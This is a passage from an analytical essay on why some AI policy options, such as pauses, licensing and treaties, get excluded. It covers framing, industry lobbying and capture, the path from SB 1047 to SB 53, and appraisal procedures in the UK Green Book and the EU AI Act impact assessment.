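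Winter and Bullock's list includes reporting to government, public disclosure, audits, whistleblower protection, information-sharing between agencies and allies, government testing of models, and definitions that a regulator can update without a new law. The "radical" part is that they would spend almost without limit, with taxpayers covering most of the cost. The burden on developers would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

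The essay weakens the trade-off, because it is hard to argue that an email every few months would lose the race with China. But it avoids the trade-off only for measures that barely hinder innovation. This rules out any option that works by slowing development, however much risk it would remove. Winter and Bullock therefore set aside a law against AI research, licensing like that of the Food and Drug Administration, a treaty prohibiting frontier development and a moratorium on building data centres.

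Winter and Bullock rule options out openly and give reasons, which most short lists don't. They argue that governments predict technology badly, that rules are hard to undo, that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Their final argument is that the treaty and the data-centre moratorium "have no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future". Unlike the others, this is a claim about the Overton window, and officials who hear it often enough from experts may treat it as a finding about the policies themselves. Winter and Bullock were prudent not to extend the claim to licensing, since the White House was reportedly considering mandatory clearance within weeks of their essay of 20 April 2026.

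Their argument may also apply to a pause, though they do not extend it that far. If it takes years to build the capacity to regulate, it presumably takes years to build the capacity to pause: a legal power to order a halt, inspectors who know where the large data centres are, and a way to confirm that training has stopped. A government without these does not have the option of pausing, even if it wants to. Winter and Bullock favour conditional rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, and a pause could take this form. They could reply that investors would leave a country whose government held such a power, and that this would harm innovation too much. Whether investors left would depend on how likely they thought the trigger was.

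### Progress as inevitable

There are reasonable grounds for believing that nobody can stop AI. Many companies and several states are developing it, the methods spread quickly, and if one developer stops, another may take its place. People who hold this view often say that preparing for AI helps citizens more than a doomed attempt to prevent it.

Scholars of science and technology describe such beliefs using a broader concept than framing, the sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff's term refers to a vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that a community shares and its institutions sustain. A frame can appear in a single speech, but an imaginary lasts longer because governments base strategies and budgets on it. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found in 2022 that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented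 AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that this locks governments in, because they are then expected to show returns on their investments and fulfil their promises.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for imaginaries of AI risk in three manifestos. The first is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. The second is by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how each text describes the future, the social order, the role of science and people's power to change course. They concluded that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's preferred remedy, and that this narrows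 the range of policies that seem viable.

The comparison is useful, but it applies the idea of inevitability too broadly. MIRI warns that disaster will follow unless governments create an "off switch" for AI development, and DAIR defends the right to refuse to build a harmful system. Neither position rules out a pause, and MIRI's is an argument for one. The study also covers only one text from each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

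They are more persuasive about assumptions buried in technical rules. Biden's 2023 executive order used a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a trigger for regulation. This threshold treats danger as a matter of scale, so it leaves out harm from a small model in a badly run benefits office, even if nobody argued against covering that harm.

For *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026. One member said of AI, "it doesn't matter if you like it or not, it's coming either way". Another expected the states that organised first to win, which is the race framing with other American states in place of China. The interviewees also stressed uncertainty about the technology and the need for public trust.

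Gaikwad and colleagues found that this reasoning favoured measures that the executive could adopt quickly and the public could see. State agencies had to keep inventories of their AI systems. But in the documents the researchers examined, no instrument in force by 8 September gave residents a specific right to challenge state decisions made with AI. Such a right fit this reasoning less well because it needed legal definitions and a statute, and its value would be visible mainly after something had gone wrong.

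Framing was only one possible cause. The council could advise but not legislate, two bills with enforcement provisions had stalled in committee, and agencies were short of staff. The study is also about the state's own use of AI, which differs from frontier development. An official in Raleigh cannot halt a training run in California, so when she says "it's coming either way," it is close to a plain description. It is a political choice when said by a member of Congress, who can vote to regulate that training run.

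### Extinction risk or present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public weighs risks, quotes the editorial and a similar piece in *The Washington Post* as examples of critics' calls to push existential risk aside.

AI Now makes the fullest case that talk of extinction crowds out other remedies. It argues that such concerns became central to the debate in 2023 and often overshadowed the harms companies were already causing, drawing attention away from passing new laws and enforcing old ones. It suggests that worry about future catastrophe may have made governments dependent on people who understood the most advanced models, many of whom worked for the developers. Most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry. A government absorbed in this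 work has less time for a union's right to bargain over workplace software, a discrimination case against the maker of a hiring tool, or a plan to break up a dominant company.

Experiments have partly tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Different groups read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point in the two studies that used a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still thought were more likely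 than catastrophe.

One result did point the other way. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Reading a few headlines is also much weaker exposure than years of news coverage. More importantly, Hoes and Gilardi measured what the public worries about, while AI Now's complaint concerns how officials spend their time, so both could be right.

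Evidence about officials would come from committee hearings, enforcement cases and staff numbers, and AI Now's own account contains some of it. AI Now praises Biden's October 2023 executive order for making the government's own use of AI more accountable. Biden signed it two days before the British government opened a summit on catastrophic risk. In a speech on the sidelines of that summit, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that discriminatory and faulty systems also demanded action. The following year, the European Union passed its AI Act, which Oldenburg and Papyshev regard as mainly about present harms. So even at its height, extinction talk did not shut out these remedies, though they might have gone further without it.

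Framing policy as a choice between the two dangers hides options that address both. Audits, liability and whistleblower protection could all help both victims of discrimination and people worried about loss of control. AI Now itself criticises the industry's campaign against SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk. DAIR and MIRI, which agree on little else, both think some systems should not be built.

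Other harms don't fit well under either extinction or discrimination. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, such as the loss of skills and addiction to chatbots. A keyword search will miss some papers, but hardly enough to explain so low a count. One remedy they discuss is encouraging users to disengage, a policy that someone choosing between the other two concerns would not think of.

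When campaigners change their message, they may also change which remedies are considered. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaigning organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link to their own lives, whereas job losses, damaged relationships and mental health problems raise concern. But legislators who take up AI because of job losses will naturally think of retraining and unemployment insurance, so the campaign could put AI on the agenda without helping to bring about a treaty on superintelligence.

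The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to move away from narratives about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. This framing may well make audiences more hopeful, but it also makes better design the obvious remedy and leaves less room to suggest breaking up a company or not building the system.

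### The renamed summits and institutes

Names are a convenient place to trace a change of framing because they are short, public and dated. The British government called its November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. The next meetings were the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The UK's AI Safety Institute also became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

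Each term suggests a different problem. "Safety" covers both accidents and attacks. "Security" suggests attackers, so it fits criminal misuse better than discrimination or a system that escapes control on its own. "Standards and innovation" suggests a service to industry, while "action" and "impact" suggest that the world is not yet getting enough out of AI.

A new name is good evidence that someone with authority wanted a different emphasis, and the announcement may explain why. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His British counterpart, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, but his department added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That statement is much better evidence than the word "security" that these subjects had become lower priorities.

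An institution's name alone does not show that it has stopped any of its work. Later in 2025, Oldenburg and Papyshev still described the British institute as working on deceptive models and loss of control, and listed bias among its topics. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock described both institutes as testing frontier models before release, and still called the British one the AI Safety Institute.

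The summits are harder to interpret because each host had its own priorities. President Macron used the Paris meeting to advertise French nuclear electricity for data centres, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". The summits' titles can also mislead. Seoul's did not include the word "safety", yet sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to publish the level of risk at which they would not develop or deploy a model.

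One policy option did lose standing around the time of the Paris summit. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The timing fits a general turn away from regulation, which AI Now attributes to electoral shifts, security concerns and pressure from Trump. The Commission's stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the text. To learn whether the new framing contributed, a researcher would have to find out why the member states and the European Parliament could not agree, and whether their objections had changed since the Commission proposed the directive in 2022.

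## Finding out who shaped the consensus

An option can also drop out because everyone officials consult agrees it would not work. They may agree because the evidence is good, or because officials chose people who already thought alike. To find out which, a researcher can ask whom the officials invited, who supplied the evidence, who paid for it, and whose wording reached the final text.

People usually suspect regulatory capture, which means steering public policy towards the interests of the industry it governs. The economist George Stigler formalized the idea in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his claim that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". In his model, established companies want strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. People who say that AI licences would protect OpenAI are making the same argument.

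In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a wider definition of capture that also covers rules that are too weak. They count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. Lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that a legislature wrote without industry influence. The definition is hard to apply because it requires deciding what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals.

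Other groups can capture a regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to universities, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, which AI may threaten and which might want a central regulator to slow it down. Companies also accuse one another of capture to defeat rules they dislike, a tactic that a LessWrong post calls *Reverse regulatory capture*. It is therefore better to investigate who influenced a policy before calling the result capture.

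### Channels of industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American researchers, think-tank staff and advocates, plus one current and one former congressional staffer. They did not approach anyone who worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time. The table lists the six channels interviewees named most often, and the last column shows where a researcher could look for each.

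| Channel | Interviews | How it works | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Companies steer officials towards certain problems, measures of safety or default rules | Workshop programmes, early outlines of a bill |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, in private or at dinners and panels | Lobbying registers, diaries |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research, lend computing power and promote scholars who agree with them | Grant lists, declarations of interest |
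| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts and publicize flattering ones | Unanswered requests for data |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people who build AI, or enjoy their company | Whom officials describe as an expert |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor content and co-host events with news outlets | Sponsorship notices |

Companies can set the agenda while appearing helpful. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A union or a civil rights group may have a strong view on whether anyone should build a system, but little to add on how to score a benchmark, so it has no reason to attend once the discussion is about scoring.

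Seventeen interviews can show that a channel exists and how it works, but "15 of 17" doesn't mean that agenda-setting accounts for most of the influence, or that 88 per cent of experts worry about it. The sample was not random. The interviewer also showed people a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, so it is harder to tell which ones they would have named unprompted. Advocates who compete with companies for officials' attention also have their own reasons to think that companies get too much of it.

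Two of the findings contradict common assumptions. Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most also did not think that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Two years later, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) took a much stronger position, describing big AI companies' control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law.

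### Who was invited

In late 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, convened the AI Insight Forums to educate senators about AI. Fortune (2023) counted nine sessions and 165 guests, including executives, investors, academics, trade unionists and campaigners. The first forum was private and included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that the industry could lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them", and Schumer's promise that the series would be balanced.

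Whether the first AI Insight Forum was balanced depends on how one classifies the attendees. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* found only three researchers, ethicists or advocates on the first guest list. One of them was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who would be grouped with the companies if attendees were sorted by employer. But the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* points out that the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also attended, and she is an advocate by any ordinary standard. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* lists attendees and their statements, so readers can make their own count.

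A guest list is also limited evidence of who had influence. At the second forum, the choice of topic may have mattered more than the choice of guests. The 21 people there included Max Tegmark, according to VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*. His organization, the Future of Life Institute, had published the best-known call for a pause seven months earlier, but senators had invited him to a session on "transformational innovation". The roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and did not propose a pause.

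Three figures for industry's share of senior European Commission officials' registered AI meetings in 2023 all come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, so they do not corroborate one another. *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, counted 97 meetings: 84 (87 per cent) with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In March 2024 the group printed 78 per cent, but wrongly described it as a share of the officials instead of the meetings. An interviewee gave Wei and colleagues a figure of 77 per cent. The later figures are probably lower because they cover more of the year.

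The same investigation found that members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, about two-thirds of them with industry, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022. Meetings peaked at 67 in March, the month two leading members proposed strict duties for systems such as ChatGPT, so lobbyists were reacting to a proposal at least as much as they were shaping one.

For most of this period, the Commission published only the meetings of about 400 top officials. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had extended this disclosure to around 1,500 officials. Earlier counts therefore miss many of the managers below the top, who are closer to the drafting. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) describes Integrity Watch EU, a free database where researchers can now search the wider records. For unpublished records, they can copy the request that Bram Vranken (2023)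 posted as *Meetings on the AI Act*, which asked for all correspondence about the Act between outside organizations and three named units of the Commission's digital department. Naming the units makes it harder for the Commission to respond with only a few ceremonial meetings.

### Who supplied the evidence

American agencies must usually invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before they finish it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI companies overwhelm this process with technical material that nobody else could produce. The researchers used language models to extract the citations from 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and checked samples by hand.

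They found nearly the opposite. Comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Companies cited websites far more often than research. They were not unusual in citing themselves. 38 organizations made 55 per cent of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, ten companies and nine universities. But when companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

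Tran and colleagues call the civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of choices before a decision-maker. A count of citations can't establish this, because an advocate can cite fifty papers in favour of one option, and they did not record which option each comment supported. They also could not measure any effect on regulators, partly because many of the proposals never became rules. A company that submits a weak written comment may still have influence if its chief executive can speak to the minister directly.

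Even a comment that an agency discusses at length may change nothing. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court.

Companies can also influence what kind of evidence officials expect. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety work to steer governments away from binding rules. Its main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, under which a developer adds safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. But when a legislature proposes a law, the same companies call the science too "nascent" to legislate on. Governments then pay for more research into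 testing, which makes the voluntary commitments look more scientific.

Both descriptions of the tests could be true. A test may be good enough for a company that can change it next month but too crude for a statute that will last ten years. Yew and Judge claim only that the tests can work against regulation, whatever anyone intended, not that the tests are useless or the companies insincere. Their argument is hard to refute because almost any safety research could work against regulation in this way.

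One of their quotations also needs context. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". But he was writing to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, and he concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A more useful way to check any company that says the science is too immature for a rule is to ask what result would make it mature enough, then see whether the company supports a rule once that result arrives.

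### Who paid

Lobbying spending is the easiest money to trace. Digital companies' declared spending in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. These figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, and cover all digital subjects, not just AI. In Washington, the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of the 2023 total, according to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen cited by Wei and colleagues.

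Research money is harder to interpret because a company doesn't need to change anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, for example with a professorship or a place on an advisory board. The scholars remain honest, but officials who consult them hear more of one view than they would from the profession as a whole. Checking individuals for bribery would miss this, so a researcher would have to compare the people officials consulted with those they could have consulted.

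The AI safety field, whose members often oppose the companies, needs the same scrutiny. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study the field's "epistemic culture", the institutions and habits through which a community decides what it knows. They trace how effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and concern about human extinction combined with technical work on AI. They find that the community spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP's summary of Ahmed's work adds that members have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, which keeps their views in the debate.

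Much of the field's money has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was funding fellowships for AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Companies had been funding similar posts. An office that cannot afford a specialist will take one that someone else pays for, and will hear about the options that the specialist knows best.

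None of this makes the field's warnings false. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that by working outside the universities, researchers worried about extinction escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. They could study superintelligence, which few university departments in 2010 would have hired anyone to do. But the loss affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If ten specialists read the same forum, trained on the same fellowship and depend on the same foundation for funding, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten specialists without those ties. The evidence is stronger when outsiders reach the same view independently, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, largely did in 2023 after long academic careers.

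Members of a network may also silence themselves, as the Springdale school administrators did. Meeting records and grant lists will not show this, but interviews might, particularly with people who have left.

### Whose wording survived

Drafts are the best evidence of influence because they show what changed. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. Corporate Europe Observatory, in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), describes the group as dominated by industry. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's few ethicists, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the group had asked him and a colleague to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people could no longer understand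 or control.

Metzinger says that the group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, first asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines used the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

Metzinger was a participant with a grievance, and only the other members could confirm who insisted on what. The change of wording from "red line" to "concern" is easier to check against the drafts. It mattered because a red line is a policy option that a lawyer could draft as a prohibition, while a concern commits nobody to anything. The change did not last in every case, since the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits social scoring. But the Act exempts military systems, so it has no equivalent of the proposed red line on autonomous weapons. Despite his complaints, Metzinger called the guidelines the best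 available anywhere.

The AI Act allows a similar comparison. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained companies' position papers from the Swedish government under freedom of information law. Meta had sent member states a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' four-column layout. The first three columns gave the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and the fourth, where the negotiators would enter their agreed text, contained Meta's suggestions. Few campaign groups have the staff to produce a document like this.

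The companies got some of what they asked for. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts from the testing requirements, and the adopted Act lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models choose between internal and external testing. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the law, and the Act exempts it except for high-risk or prohibited uses. Both companies also opposed any duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but they mostly lost, because the Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In November 2023, before the negotiators finished, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the big companies had "largely succeeded".

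A match between a company's request and the final text does not prove that the request shaped the text. The French government also wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models, because it hoped that the start-up Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI. To attribute a clause to Microsoft, a researcher would need to show that negotiators would have written something else without Microsoft's request.

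### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed two AI safety bills by Senator Scott Wiener, one before and one after an expert report. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Both bills cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, although SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

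| Duty | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, over liability for other people's misuse |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | Li, on behalf of open-source developers |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No, but large developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Unclear |
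| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Yes | No | Anthropic, as a duplicate of federal plans |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes, with a further report on each new model | Few specific objections |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Few specific objections |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on serious risks | Anthropic, which wanted narrower protection |

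OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 as a whole, so they could be listed in almost every row. Yew and Judge record that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August, so the bill Newsom vetoed was already a compromise with one developer.

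The surviving duties are mostly about information. SB 53 requires developers to write down what they will do, publish it, follow it and report what goes wrong. It drops the duties that could have stopped a release or given an outsider the power to check what developers do. The maximum penalty also fell, from a tenth of the cost of a model's training computation for a first violation to $1 million.

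Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models does not explain this pattern, since he then signed a law that concentrates on the largest developers. (He may have thought that a narrow law does less damage if all it requires is disclosure.)

The expert report explains more about how the consensus formed. After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. The group favoured transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and independent assessment, and Wiener drew on the report when he expanded SB 53. Its principles did not include a duty to withhold dangerous models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 the previous summer, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Those facts are not enough to discredit the report, because her two co-leads had other backgrounds,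 the group took comments on a published draft, and its case for disclosure can be judged on evidence that anyone can read.

The working group had recommended independent assessment, so its advice does not explain why SB 53 lacks an audit requirement. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that clause before the final vote in September.

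### Learning or capture

Lawmakers should often change their minds after talking to companies. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because developers know things about their systems that nobody else does. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Early drafts of SB 1047, for example, seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model. Open-source developers explained that they could not switch off a copy on someone else's computer, and Wiener limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The objection was correct, anyone could verify it, and the amendment went no further than the objection required.

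If officials change a policy because they have learned something, their reason should convince someone with no stake in it, and the change should be in proportion to that reason. A valid point about open-source models justifies an exception for them, but not dropping the shutdown duty for companies that keep their models on their own servers. It is also a bad sign when an objection still carries weight after the text has been revised to address it. For example, Li criticized the shutdown duty in August 2024, some weeks after Wiener narrowed it.

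The order of events helps too. If an official changed her position after a new study or a failed trial, she probably learned from it. A change that followed a private meeting and came with no new argument is more suspect, although someone may have made one in the meeting, which the minutes would show. Researchers can also compare places where the industry has less at stake. If Brazil and Canada, which have few frontier developers, dropped the same duty for the same reason, that reason is more likely to be sound.

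A company's support for a rule that burdens it is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want a law to codify what they already do, so that compliance costs them little and competitors have to catch up. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, when it was already publishing a safety framework of the kind the law requires. A reader can assess the endorsement as evidence of good faith by comparing each of the law's duties with the company's practice at the time and counting only those that required it to do something new.

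For SB 53, the removal of the audit requirement most deserves investigation, because experts had recommended independent assessment and the clause was dropped within about two months. The committee analyses and the letters that companies and trade associations sent to legislators between July and September 2025 would show who wanted it removed. If these groups argued that there were too few competent auditors, a later start date would have addressed the objection, and the July text already delayed audits by more than four years.

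## Finding the official procedures that cut the list

Checking the framing and the guest lists may not explain why an option is missing, because routine procedure can remove one without anyone arguing against it. Most official procedures have published rules, so a researcher can often find the exact step that removed the option.

### From long list to short list

*The Green Book (2026)* is the UK government's guidance on option appraisal. Departments must follow it for significant public spending and should use it when they appraise regulations. It has four steps, and an AI policy option can fail at any of them.

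First, officials write down why the government should act and what exactly it wants to achieve. Ministers choose the objectives. Suppose a minister wants to "reduce the risk of a serious AI incident while making Britain the fastest-growing AI economy in Europe". An option that fails the objectives must not reach the short list, and a pause cannot meet the growth objective, so the minister has ruled out a pause without mentioning it.

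Second, officials collect a long list and test each entry against critical success factors, the attributes an option needs in order to work. The five basic ones are fit with the objectives and with other policies, value for money, capable suppliers, affordability and achievability. Officials may add constraints, and the guidance's examples include legal requirements, timing and "social acceptability". Adding the last of these makes being inside the Overton window a pass-or-fail test. An official can properly reject a pause because she thinks the public would not accept it, though she ought to have better evidence than her own impression of public opinion.

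The recommended way to cut the list is a filter with five categories: scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding. People in a workshop rate the choices in each category green, amber or red, and discard the reds. They take the categories in order and treat the best choice in each as settled before moving to the next, so early choices limit later ones. If they decide that the scope is "AI used by public bodies", nobody will suggest licensing frontier developers when they reach solutions.

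The short list should have about five options. One is business as usual, which is always kept as a benchmark. The others are usually the minimum that would meet the objectives, a preferred way forward, a more ambitious version of it and a less ambitious one. Officials may add options of a different design but don't have to, so a minister could receive three versions of the same idea, such as a disclosure rule without audits, one with audits and one with more frequent audits.

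Third, officials estimate the costs, benefits and risks of the shortlisted options, in pounds where they can. With a few exceptions, they count only effects on UK residents. If an AI treaty made everyone on Earth safer, officials would count the benefit to less than one per cent of the people it protected, but all of Britain's costs of negotiating and enforcing it.

Finally, they recommend a single preferred option, but they are not supposed to pick whichever has the highest ratio of benefits to costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists over-emphasis on that ratio as a problem to correct.

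Officials must write a short paragraph explaining each rating, with the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the business case or impact assessment should explain why options did or did not go forward. These explanations help anyone tracing a missing option. But according to the guidance, officials are often tempted to skip the long list and go straight to detailed analysis. The first thing to ask a department for is therefore the long list, because if it has none, nobody has appraised the missing option.

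### The options behind the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with its proposal for the AI Act, compares five policy options with a baseline of no dedicated AI law.

| Option | What the EU would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, binding only on providers who sign up |
| 2 | Write or revise rules sector by sector |
| 3 | Pass one law with binding requirements for high-risk AI and bans on certain systems |
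| 3+ | Do the same, and add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
| 4 | Pass one law with binding requirements for all AI, whatever the risk |

The Commission preferred 3+, and the Act it proposed follows that design.

Apart from Option 2, the options vary only in who faces requirements, from nobody to everybody. None of the five would cap the computing power used in training, pause development, seek a treaty or make developers obtain a licence. Option 3 comes closest to licensing because it requires a check before a high-risk system goes on sale. But an outside body would do this check mainly for AI built into products. Most other providers would check their own systems and then register them in an EU database.

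Timing probably explains these gaps better than suppression does. April 2021 was nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and the Commission was worried about opaque software in areas such as recruitment and policing, where a cap on training runs would have made little sense. A researcher who suspects another reason can start with the assessment's section on options discarded at an early stage. After ChatGPT, the European Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so computing power entered the law even though it had never been a main option in the appraisal.

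Liability left the list in a different way. The Commission planned three linked initiatives and assigned liability to a separate one, due about a year later. This was sensible, since liability law has its own experts and history, but it meant that the AI Act's negotiators did not have to settle how victims would sue. When the Commission gave up on the AI Liability Directive in 2025, the Act contained no substitute, though a revised directive on defective products, which covers software, filled part of the gap. When an official says another file will deal with an option, it is worth checking that file every few months.

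The range of options was also fixed long before most people were paying attention. *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* (Gasparotti and Harta, 2020) reports that a draft policy paper leaked in mid-January 2020. A summary from their think tank, cep's *European strategy for artificial intelligence* (2020), lists the draft's three main options as a voluntary label, requirements for public authorities, and mandatory requirements for high-risk uses. The 2021 table still includes the first and third, but not rules for public authorities alone. Press reports of the leak also described a possible ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places, which the Commission left out of the paper it published in February 2020.

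Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that by July 2020 the Commission's options ranged from the status quo to binding criteria for all AI applications. The public had seven weeks to comment, until 10 September, and the Commission received more than 130 comments. Anyone who wanted licensing included among the options had to ask then, nine months before the proposal drew news coverage.

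As an internal check, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board then reviews the quality of the analysis in the Commission's draft assessments and can send them back. It rejected the first draft of this assessment in December 2020, and its *Opinion* on the second was positive. The Board can object that a list of options is too narrow, but it has no duty to think of options that outsiders failed to propose.

### How much evidence an option needs

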